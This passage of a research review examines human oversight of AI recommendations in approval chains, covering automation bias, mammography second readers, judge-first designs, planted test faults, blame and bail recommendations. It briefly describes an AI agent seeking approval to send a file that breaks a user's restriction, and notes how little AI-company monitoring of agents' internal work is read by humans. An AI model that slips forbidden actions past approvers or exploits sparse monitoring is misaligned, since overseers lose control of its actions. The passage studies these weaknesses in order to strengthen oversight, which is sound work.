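| Healthy breasts cleared | 71.5% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

Second readers raised accuracy by nearly seven percentage points when the AI read first, but by only half a point when a radiologist did. The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI's initial accuracy was so much lower. The paper's abstract gives these two figures as the accuracy of the first readers, but its results show that they are for the final decisions.

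To separate the second readers' behaviour from the quality of the first reading, Sossavi and colleagues compared cases in which the first reading was equally right or wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). They conclude that second readers were more willing to correct the AI than a colleague. Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. For example, if second readers corrected 40% of their colleagues' mistakes, doubling the odds would mean correcting about 57% of the AI's.

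The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. It often marked large, harmless calcium deposits, and second readers dismissed 63% of those marks, but only 21% of its marks on harmless lumps. Some of its marks contained only normal tissue. A radiologist acting as first reader probably makes fewer such obvious mistakes, so a higher correction rate for the AI does not necessarily mean that second readers examined its marks more carefully.

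There are other reasons to treat the study with caution. Hera-MI, which makes the AI, is among the authors' affiliations, although the main result does not favour its product. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The table of outcomes implies that about 75% of first readings were correct, but the separate accuracy rates for the AI and the radiologists, who each supplied half of those readings, average about 79%. Nearly two in five of the women had cancer, so the second readers had much more reason to stay alert than they would in ordinary screening.

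### Why second checkers correct some errors and miss others

The Berlin and Strasbourg results may differ because the second checkers followed very different first checkers. The Strasbourg AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, and the second readers had studied a one-page summary of its performance and typical mistakes before they began. The Berlin robot had marked 72 defects without an error before it first missed one. People seem to check more carefully when they can see that the first checker makes mistakes.

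Experiments with human first checkers support this. Cymek describes one in which people proofread a document after someone else. They spent less time and missed more errors only if the first reader had been highly reliable. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, had second inspectors search ultrasound images of a copper part for flaws. Those told that the first inspector was very experienced did not slacken, and Bertović reports that they performed better. The first inspector had found only 66% of the flaws, so the second inspectors could see that their work was needed.

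On this point, a good AI at the payroll company is closer to the Berlin robot. An approver who reviews ten of the requests it lets through each week would see about one faulty request a year. If she missed it, she might never learn that the AI had been wrong.

The type of error also matters. Most of the Strasbourg AI's mistakes were false alarms, which the second reader could see marked on the screen. All five of the robot's mistakes were missed defects, which left no mark on the screen. A checker has to search everywhere to find a missed defect but only has to judge one place to correct a false alarm.

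Second readers in Strasbourg also corrected a larger share of false alarms (193 of 394, or 49%) than of missed cancers (20 of 52, or 38%) across all first readers. They raised the share of cancers found by more than six percentage points after a radiologist's first reading but by less than two after the AI's, partly because they dismissed 13 marks where the AI had correctly spotted a cancer. Each group had only about 184 readings of breasts with cancer, so the difference between those gains could be due to chance. Still, the improvement after the AI's reading came almost entirely from clearing healthy women.

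Misses can be harder to correct even when nobody sees the AI's verdict. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) used 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye that three specialists had already labelled separately. They simulated a process in which an AI and one specialist read each photograph independently, and a second specialist settled any disagreement. The process corrected the AI only if both specialists disagreed with it.

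| Disease | AI's false alarms corrected | AI's misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 64–94% of 358 | 3–30% of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 90–97% of 72 | 46–54% of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | Nearly all of 492 | None or 1 of 2 |

The ranges show the results for different pairs of specialists. The gap most likely arose because the AI and the specialists found the same photographs difficult. The specialists disagreed with one another far more about macular degeneration than about diabetic retinopathy, and they corrected a smaller share of the AI's misses of macular degeneration. Social loafing and automation bias can't explain the gap, because the specialists labelled the photographs without seeing the AI's answers or each other's. Two of the study's four authors work for VUNO, which makes the AI, but this result does not favour the product.

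In a sign-off chain, a miss is a wrong "approve" and a false alarm is a wrong "reject". The evidence suggests people are worse at finding wrong approvals, so later approvers are likely to be better at rescuing sound suppliers than at stopping bad ones. In workflows where an AI rejection ends the process, like Microsoft's expense example, wrong approvals are the only clear mistakes later approvers can correct.

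Knowing who checked first may also affect how carefully the next person looks. In the Strasbourg study, second readers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether that reader was the AI or a radiologist, and in 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). The abstract attributes the difference to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but these rates also include cases where the first reader was a radiologist. Second readers may have used what they knew about the AI's typical mistakes, or been more comfortable overruling a machine than a colleague.

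That willingness to overrule the AI does harm when the AI is right. All 13 of the correctly marked cancers that second readers dismissed had been marked by the AI. People in other jobs do not always correct machines more readily than they correct colleagues. The Greek teachers who reviewed exam marks left more of the harsh marking in place when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. The label "AI" probably matters less than what the checker knows about that particular system's errors.

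### Longer chains

None of these experiments had three or more approvers review one AI recommendation. The most encouraging result for longer chains is that first checkers in Berlin kept working hard even though someone else would check after them. Bertović found the same with first inspectors. If this holds in a chain of human approvers, at least one check would be careful. But when an AI screens the requests first, every human approver follows a checker that is nearly always right, so even the person the company calls its first approver may behave like the second checkers in Berlin.

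Extra approvers can make a chain worse if each one leads the others to relax. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe a theoretical model by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Suppose this means 15 percentage points, and one approver working alone catches 60% of faults. Two approvers who each catch 45% would together catch about 70%, three who each catch 30% would catch about 66%, and four who each catch 15% would catch about 48%, fewer than one approver alone. The exact figures are invented, and no experiment has shown that effort keeps falling at this rate. But under the model, a company that adds a fourth signature after a failure could end up with more failures.

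Experiments on longer sequences of people have produced mixed results. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt compared groups whose members saw earlier answers with groups whose members answered independently. On one set of 25 questions, the majority answer was correct more often in the independent groups in every session except one, which was a tie. In one session, the independent group's majority was correct on 24 questions, compared with 17 for the group that saw earlier answers. Early mistakes can spread through a sequence when people treat previous answers as evidence.

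But people who see an earlier answer can also correct it. The University of Marburg's *Neuer Preprint* (2021) describes three experiments in which four or six people answered general-knowledge questions in turn, and each could change the previous person's answer. Accuracy rose along the sequence, and the last answer was slightly better than the average of independent answers. According to the University of Marburg's *New publication on sequential collaboration* (2024), part of the benefit came from letting people opt out when they had nothing to add. Approvers usually can't opt out. A finance director who knows nothing about encryption still has to approve or reject the payroll software, and if she approves it, her signature looks like a judgement on the whole product, including the encryption.

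These groups also reached their decisions differently from a sign-off chain. Frey and van de Rijt counted majorities, and the Marburg researchers used the last answer, while in a typical chain any single approver can stop a request. One approver who ignores the others can therefore catch a fault even if all her colleagues copied the AI. The same rule also increases false alarms. If each of three independent approvers wrongly rejects 5% of sound requests, the chain rejects about 14% of them, so more independent checks also mean more delays.

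At the payroll company, the three departments look for different faults, so they provide little backup for one another. If only one department could catch any given fault, and its approver did so 20% of the time, 16 of the 20 faults that the AI missed would pass, the same number as if the later approvers had copied the first. In such a chain, social loafing between departments matters less than whether the one qualified reviewer does her own check.

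A company whose later approvers actually repeat the earlier checks can measure what they add by planting faulty requests. Suppose the first approver stops 12 of 20, and the second stops 1 of the remaining 8. The company can then plant the same 8 faults in new requests and send them to the second approver without the earlier approvals or the AI's verdict. If she now catches most of them, seeing the approvals or the verdict probably made her miss them before. If she still catches only one, the faults may be beyond her expertise, and another approver with the same background would be unlikely to catch many more.

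## Whether redesigning the approval step restores scrutiny

If an approver misses faults because she has already seen the AI's verdict, the company can hide the verdict until she has made a decision. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because she has to think about the case before she can rely on the advice. Other proposals would change what she knows about the AI, what her screen shows, how often she encounters a fault, or how much work it takes to reject a case. Some of these have done badly in well-designed tests, and others have not been tested with AI recommendations.

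### Judging first

Cognitive forcing did well in earlier experiments. A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that it can reduce overreliance on AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users rated their trust in an AI as they worked. When a user's trust rose above 8 out of 10, the software showed the recommendation but made the user wait ten seconds before deciding. The pause improved users' reliance on the AI and their accuracy.

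The benefit seems to depend on what people think about while they wait. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people review AI-written plans, some of which contained errors. The people who were asked about the plan's assumptions judged most accurately. Those who were asked a "what if" question were less accurate than people who got no prompt.

The most demanding test of a redesigned approval step so far had poor results. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw an AI's answer before they listened. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

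The physicians had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers made it right about nine of the first ten recordings, then six, five and none in the next three blocks. Across both groups, the physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the group that judged before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, and the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

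That gap may be due to chance. For the last block alone, a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.09 and a plausible range from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 2. Even so, judging first is unlikely to have helped much when the AI was always wrong.

The judge-first group's first answers did not become measurably less accurate as the AI got worse. The harm came afterwards, when physicians changed right answers to wrong ones. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so any physician who disagreed with it was right, and every change to match it was a mistake. Physicians also became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were as good as before. They seem to have taken the disagreements as a sign that their own judgement was getting worse. Only 6 of the 48 said without prompting that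 the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked.

The AI in the trial was wrong ten times in a row, so the results are better evidence about whether people notice a broken system than about whether they catch one bad approval in five hundred. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so Schlicker and colleagues can't separate the effect of that mismatch from the effect of the AI's errors. The physicians also worked alone, whereas BancaMia used committees. Those committees decided more cases when they knew a credit score was coming, and everyone in the room would see the score.

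Even if a reviewer judges a request before seeing the AI's recommendation, the AI may still sway her final decision. A company could therefore keep both answers. If the security reviewer says "reject" and the AI says "approve", the software would send the file to a second analyst instead of inviting the reviewer to change her mind. Baek and colleagues simulated something similar with eye photographs, but nobody seems to have tried it in a sign-off chain. If the two disagreed about 5% of the 982 requests that pass the AI, the company would pay for about 49 extra reviews. Having each reviewer do her whole review before she gets the AI's opinion would add more work than that, although Schlicker and colleagues point out that the practice might help her keep her skills.

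### Warnings and reminders

The physicians may have doubted themselves instead of the AI because of the 96% figure. Telling approvers that the AI makes mistakes is an obvious and easy remedy. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this remedy in the 93-participant hiring experiment that Romeo and Conti describe.

The participants, mostly psychology students, had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants for a job, and then did the same for a second job. A dashboard rated each applicant. For each job it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it hadn't recognised an academic title. One group received only basic instructions. A second also read that such systems make errors and that they must check the ratings. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and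 that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Right applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
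| Participants' rating of their own decisions (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning led people to check more, but they did not choose measurably better applicants, perhaps partly because of where they looked. For the second job, the clear increase was in time spent on transcripts of applicants' chats with a bot, but the dashboard's errors were visible only on other pages. People who received the warning still rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did. A finance reviewer could similarly respond to a warning by rereading the supplier's brochure, which may not reveal the error.

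People in the third group said they felt more responsible, but they checked no more than the group with basic instructions. In earlier flight-simulator studies, making people responsible for their accuracy reduced automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment expect someone to evaluate them anyway, which would hide the effect of a reminder.

The experiment may have underestimated the effect of both messages. Most participants already chose at least four of the five right applicants, so they had little room to improve. The researchers also excluded four people who finished both tasks unusually fast, the kind of people a company would most want a warning to reach.

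The experiment also compared a single overall score for each applicant with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People who saw the single score did less checking only on the overview page, where they spent about 40% less time but also had less to read.

A more specific warning may work better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study in which 272 people each saw one of five kinds of information about an AI's performance. People made better decisions when they saw the AI's record on similar earlier cases, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Seeing its overall accuracy, the figure that companies usually give, did not improve their decisions.

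The payroll company could replace "96% accurate" with "auditors later found faults in 3 of the last 40 payroll suppliers this system approved", but it would first have to audit those suppliers. It would also have to interpret a clean record cautiously, because even if auditors found no faults in the 40, the true fault rate could be as high as 7%.

### Stating the consequence

A warning gives an approver a reason to look for a fault but doesn't make the fault easier to find. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests in which the evidence of a fault lies several steps back. In the paper's example, a user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent later asks permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary,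 but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the consequence in one statement above the buttons, with links to the supporting log entries. For report.csv, the statement gave the attachment's source (raw invoice rows) and recipient (the auditor), but not whether sending it would break the rules.

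| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, restriction and log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, which Hossain and colleagues estimated at 7.9 percentage points after adjusting for the type and order of the tasks. The 95% interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the statement may have made no difference. The statement did not help with violations that depended on a link between several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with the log and the same number with the statement.

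The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, which matters more when faults are rare. At the payroll company, about 2 of the 982 requests that pass the AI are faulty. If reviewers there behaved like the volunteers, moving from the first screen to the fourth would stop 0.6 more faulty requests, but it would also hold up about 57 more sound ones and add nearly five hours of reading. That is a small burden for a $180,000 contract, particularly if the reviewer can ask a question instead of refusing, but it probably isn't justified for stationery.

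The statements in this study were always correct. In practice, software has to write them, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent. The volunteers also saw no "approve" verdict, so the study can't show whether clear evidence would outweigh that verdict.

### Planted test cases

An approver who almost never finds a fault has little reason to look at the evidence, however good it is. The company can make faults less rare by planting cases with known faults among the real ones. It can use these cases to raise the approver's catch rate as well as to measure it.

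Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, ran four experiments in which students searched screens of letters for a rare target, such as a T among Ls. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In one part of each experiment, the researchers mixed in 50 screens with planted targets, usually showing the students afterwards where the target had been. In the fourth experiment, with 81 students, the planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms remained below 2%.

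The students improved only at finding the kinds of targets that the researchers had planted. When they had to look for both T and O but every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking suggests this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, without inspecting more of each screen. Similarly, a finance reviewer who is shown planted bank letters with false account numbers may get better at spotting those but no better at noticing that a supplier belongs to the purchasing manager's brother.

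The experiments also planted targets at a high rate. In the fourth, the planted screens raised the share of screens with a target from 20% to 40%. The payroll company would need about 107 planted requests a year to make even 10% of the finance reviewer's queue faulty.

Fewer planted faults might be enough if missing one has consequences for her. In the effort model, she skips a check that costs $20 because it is worth only $6 to her. If the company plants 20 faulty requests a year among the 982, checking becomes worthwhile for her when missing a planted fault costs her about $1,170, perhaps in lost bonus. Without planted faults, the company would have to raise her loss from a real fault to about $16,400.

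But the company may not want her to check everything. Examining all 1,002 requests would cost about $20,000 in her time and stop an average of 1.2 more real faults a year. Stopping them would save the company $6,000 if each fault costs $5,000, and $60,000 if each costs $50,000. Planted cases therefore make sense for large purchases, where the extra checking saves more than it costs.

Airports have long used the method. Many countries require software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results are too low go back for training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. However, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic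 Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the images sometimes contain visible artifacts, which a screener could learn to spot instead of the weapons.

At least one proposal would use planted cases alongside AI recommendations, a combination that neither the student experiments nor the airport research tested. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, suggests that banks periodically insert wrong actions among an AI agent's proposals, intercept them before they do harm, and measure how many the reviewers catch. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the bank could no longer classify the agent as one whose important actions are all approved by a person.

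### Independent double checks

Where two people check for the same faults, the company can keep the second from seeing what the first concluded. In the Berlin experiments, checkers who worked blind like this showed no loss of effort. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) also supports independent checking. In that study, 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route. They identified these trains more accurately when they checked independently than when they checked together. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

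People in the rail study were also more accurate when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse them. Approvers are matching when they compare an account number with a bank's letter, but they have to analyse when they decide whether an exception in an auditor's report puts salary data at risk. A second opinion on that decision may be more necessary but also less reliable.

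An independent check requires a full second review, and the two reviewers can't settle a doubt by talking until both have recorded a decision. Neither the rail study nor the blind Berlin experiments involved AI advice. If the payroll company hides the first analyst's verdict but gives both analysts the same AI summary, both can still miss the same fault, so the second analyst should start from the original documents.

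### Equal effort, rotation and limits on volume

Approving often takes one click, while rejecting requires a written reason. Beck and colleagues showed in the emissions experiment that extra work for rejecting leads to fewer rejections. This doesn't show that extra work for approving would lead to better approvals. The 2025 review *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists extra clicks and disclaimers among the ways to slow users down, but Becker and colleagues note that forcing people to wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets.

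*Think Before You Accept* (2026) came close to testing equal effort with AI advice. Students decided which of eight AI suggestions to use in their writing, four sound and four flawed, and some students had to justify their choices. However, a software error prevented students who didn't have to give reasons from selecting more than one suggestion when they wanted to accept only some of them. The researchers therefore did not analyse which suggestions that group accepted, which ruled out the most useful comparison.

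Making rejection easier may be less burdensome than making approval harder. Spending five minutes on a written reason for each of the year's 982 approvals would take about 82 hours, and many of the reasons would be just "no issues". In the effort model, a rejection that cost the finance reviewer $500 was worthwhile for her only if the chance of a fault was above 10%. If she could send the supplier a question at a cost of $50, that would be worthwhile above a 1% chance, though she would also question more sound suppliers.

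Rotation means moving approvers between queues before their responses become automatic. Official guidance recommends it to prevent collusion, but there seems to be no experiment on whether it restores scrutiny of AI recommendations. Rotation also loses experience, since a reviewer who has handled payroll suppliers for three years may know what a normal contract looks like and her replacement won't.

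Limits on volume have indirect support. Anthropic's testers stopped a larger share of dangerous commands early in a session than after 50 prompts. In Yan's experiment, however, people who saw fewer prompts were no stricter. No trial seems to have tested whether approvers catch more problems when the number of AI recommendations they handle in a day is capped. AI companies already severely limit human review of their AI agents' internal work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of this work each week, and that people read about 50. Such a limit gives reviewers time to read, but it helps only if the software picks the right records.

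### The payroll request, redesigned

For the $180,000 payroll contract, the best-supported changes are to put the relevant facts on the screen, keep repeated checks independent, and plant test cases. The AI would first list missing documents, compare the bank details, and find the passages that matter in long reports. The three reviewers would then work at the same time, without seeing one another's decisions or any verdict or score from the AI.

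| Approver | Sees before deciding | Sees after deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | What human resources needs, the trial account, contact details for two customers, and the support terms | The AI's verdict on quality |
| Security | "The supplier's backups would hold unencrypted salary data", with a link to the page of the auditor's report, and a list of missing documents | The AI's verdict on security and its record with similar suppliers |
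| Finance | The supplier's bank details beside the bank's letter, its accounts and its credit report | The AI's verdict on finance and its record with similar suppliers |
| Procurement director | All three decisions with reasons, any disagreement with the AI and how a second reviewer settled it, and what the company would be committing to | Whether the request was a planted test |

Each reviewer could approve, approve with conditions, ask a question or reject. Whichever they chose, they would have to write one line naming the document they based the choice on. If a reviewer's decision differed from the AI's verdict, a second person with the same expertise would read the original documents without seeing either answer. The first three reviewers would learn whether a request had been a test only after the director had decided.

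Hiding the verdict is the least certain part of this design, given the heart sound trial. The main reason to hide it is to give the company a record of what each reviewer thought on her own. The director sees more than the others because she has to combine three different reviews, which she can't do blind. A stationery renewal would need none of this and could go through an automated check.

The company could test the design by using it for a random half of its large purchases and planting the same faults in both halves. Suppose reviewers catch 20% of planted faults with the old screens and 40% with the new ones. The company would need about 80 planted faults in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 20 faults a year across both halves, this would take eight years, so companies that use the same approval software would have to pool their results.

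## Who answers for a wrong approval

Suppose the supplier on the $180,000 payroll contract kept its backups unencrypted, and thieves copied every employee's salary and bank details. The auditor's report in the file mentioned the backups on page 31, but the AI left this out of its summary and recommended approval. The quality, security and finance reviewers all approved without opening the report, and the procurement director signed last.

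When employees ask who is responsible for a wrong approval, they could be asking four different questions. A person causes a wrong approval if it would not have happened without her. She is to blame if she also could and should have acted differently. She is accountable if she has to explain her decision to someone who can impose consequences, even if she did nothing wrong. She is liable if the law makes her bear those consequences, for example by paying compensation.

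All four signatories caused this approval, since any of them could have stopped it. But it would be unfair to blame the finance reviewer, whose job was to check the supplier's accounts. The director has to explain why the company bought the software, whatever she knew about the backups. The company may have to compensate its employees even if none of its staff was careless.

| | Caused it | To blame | Has to explain | Liable |
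|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security reviewer | Yes | Yes, if she had time to read the report | Her review of data security | Rarely in person |
| Quality and finance reviewers | Yes | No | Their own reviews | Unlikely |
| Procurement director | Yes | If she knew the reviews were superficial | The decision to buy | Depends on her position |
| AI system | Probably | No | Cannot | No |
| AI's supplier | Probably | If it hid a known weakness | How well the system works | Depends on the contract |
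| The company | Yes | If it made careful review impossible | The whole process | Probably |

The last column varies by country. According to *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), the dominant view in philosophy is that only beings with the capacities of adult humans can be morally responsible. On this view, the AI is not to blame.

### The problem of many hands

In a passage that Braham and van Hees quote, Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials shape each government decision that it is hard, even in theory, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person caused and whether she could have acted otherwise.

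Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that this approach identifies more people than organisations like to admit, as long as investigators reject some familiar excuses. One is "if I hadn't signed, someone else would have". The replacement could say the same, so accepting this excuse would leave nobody responsible. "The AI had already passed it" is weaker still, because the security reviewer's rejection would have stopped the contract whatever the AI recommended.

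"I didn't know" is an excuse only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. The security reviewer had the report in her file. If the director knew that reviewers had four minutes for each file, she should have expected them to miss things, and she can be at fault even if she did not foresee this particular omission.

Approvers who say "I had no choice" usually had options, but someone else set them. If the security reviewer had sixty files to clear that day, she could not have read them all, but she could still have read the one about salary data or told her manager that the queue was too long. Thompson would judge her by the options she actually had.

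Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. It is hard to name one person who caused the theft, but easy to name the person who failed to read the auditor's report. Braham and van Hees call responsibility fragmented when different people answer for different features of an outcome. They distinguish this from a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible. A void could arise at the payroll company if the security reviewer's instructions covered only the supplier's main system and nobody else was assigned to ask about backups. Everyone could then do their job well and still leave the data at risk.

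Even when individuals are at fault, the harm can be far greater than their mistakes. Skipping a page is a small lapse, but the theft affects the whole workforce. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint people who answer for the design of a process and for correcting its defects. These people need to be independent and know the organisation well, which is a difficult combination because the best-informed people are usually insiders. In a sign-off chain, this person is the process owner, who decides who reviews what, how long they get and what the AI shows them.

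### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An approver is in this position only if she had little control over the result, other people had more, and observers blame her anyway.

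Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, and the indicator they relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged that night. Two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

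Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, so the pilots had to take over a plane that mostly flew itself. They pulled its nose up when they needed to push it down. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice over and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane. News reports focused on the pilots. Elish writes that in aviation, "while control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

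One objection is that a person who accepts a role accepts its duties. The security reviewer took a paid job checking suppliers. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* argues that following an automated cue without consulting readily available evidence is plausibly negligent. The reviewer also had far more time than the Air France pilots, who had about four minutes to understand a confusing emergency.

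This is a good reply in the payroll case if the reviewer had the time, knowledge and authority to do what the role required. If the company gave her sixty files a day and criticised her for delays, it was only asking for her signature, even though it called the task a review. Accepting the job doesn't make her responsible for work that nobody could have done, although it might oblige her to say that the work was impossible.

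It can also be hard to show that observers have misplaced the blame. The operators and pilots in Elish's examples did make serious mistakes, and she chose the cases to illustrate the idea. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public. An approver may be safer from unfair blame if her company investigates before it makes a statement.

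### Blame in experiments

If Elish is right, people will tend to blame the human when the cause of a mistake is unclear. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four studies with about 1,800 participants. Each participant read about a two-member bank-loan team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was always human, and the other was either a human or an AI. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault.

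Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held a human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the human's teammate was an AI rather than another person, even when they imagined themselves in the role. In the first study, they rated their own responsibility at 47.8 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. They thought the AI had less freedom to act, which seemed to explain the difference. The result supports part of Elish's argument, but it can't show that the blame was unfair, because the stories people judged had no correct answer.

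*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) seems to show the opposite, but its result is compatible with the earlier one. In its first experiment, 50 people read about harm involving an AI and its user, and gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. People may blame an AI more than its user and still blame the user more than they would have if the user had worked with a person instead. The details of a story also affect how much control each party seems to have had.

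An approver who blames the AI for a wrong approval would probably be punished no more than one who blames a colleague. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged someone who had followed selfish advice. They held a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI one (37.8 compared with 35.7), but they did not punish the person who followed the advice any less when the adviser was human.

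To study how responsible overseers feel, Faas and colleagues asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software limited each person to six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

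The people with one option could also have rejected it, but participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of cases, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. An approver is in a similar position if her only alternative to clicking "approve" is to return the file to a queue that sends it straight back to her.

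### Following the AI and overriding it

Doctors face a similar question when a patient sues. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one interviewee expected that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died, "it's still the psychiatrist's fault". Other interviewees worried about the legal risk of departing from the AI's advice. There are few real cases so far. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

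For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people to judge an invented malpractice case. A cancer patient was harmed after her doctor gave her either a standard or non-standard dose of a drug. An AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table rearranges the results by the dose the patient received.

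| Who judged | Dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 60.07 for the German physicians' last acceptance rating, which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

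In every row, participants judged the same dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, and four of the six differences are statistically significant. All three groups rated the doctor lowest when she gave a non-standard dose against the AI's advice. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable, probably because following the AI counted in the doctor's favour but departing from normal practice counted against her.

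By analogy, a reviewer who approves a bad supplier will look better if the AI said "approve" than if it said "reject". That gives her a personal reason to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right. But the study covers only one medical scenario, and judges in a real case would hear much more about what the doctor knew.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

If recommendations protect people from blame, they should change decisions even when they add no information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tests this in Kentucky, where a court officer phones a judge soon after an arrest and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. From March 2011, a checklist gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24, which the officer could report to the judge as low, moderate or high risk.

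In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges should not require money bail in low and moderate risk cases, those with scores of 13 or less. Judges could override this by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk". High-risk cases got no recommendation, and the scores were calculated as before.

In Albright's model, a judge thinks about her reputation and requires money when

chance of misconduct × cost to her of misconduct > chance of detention × cost to her of detention

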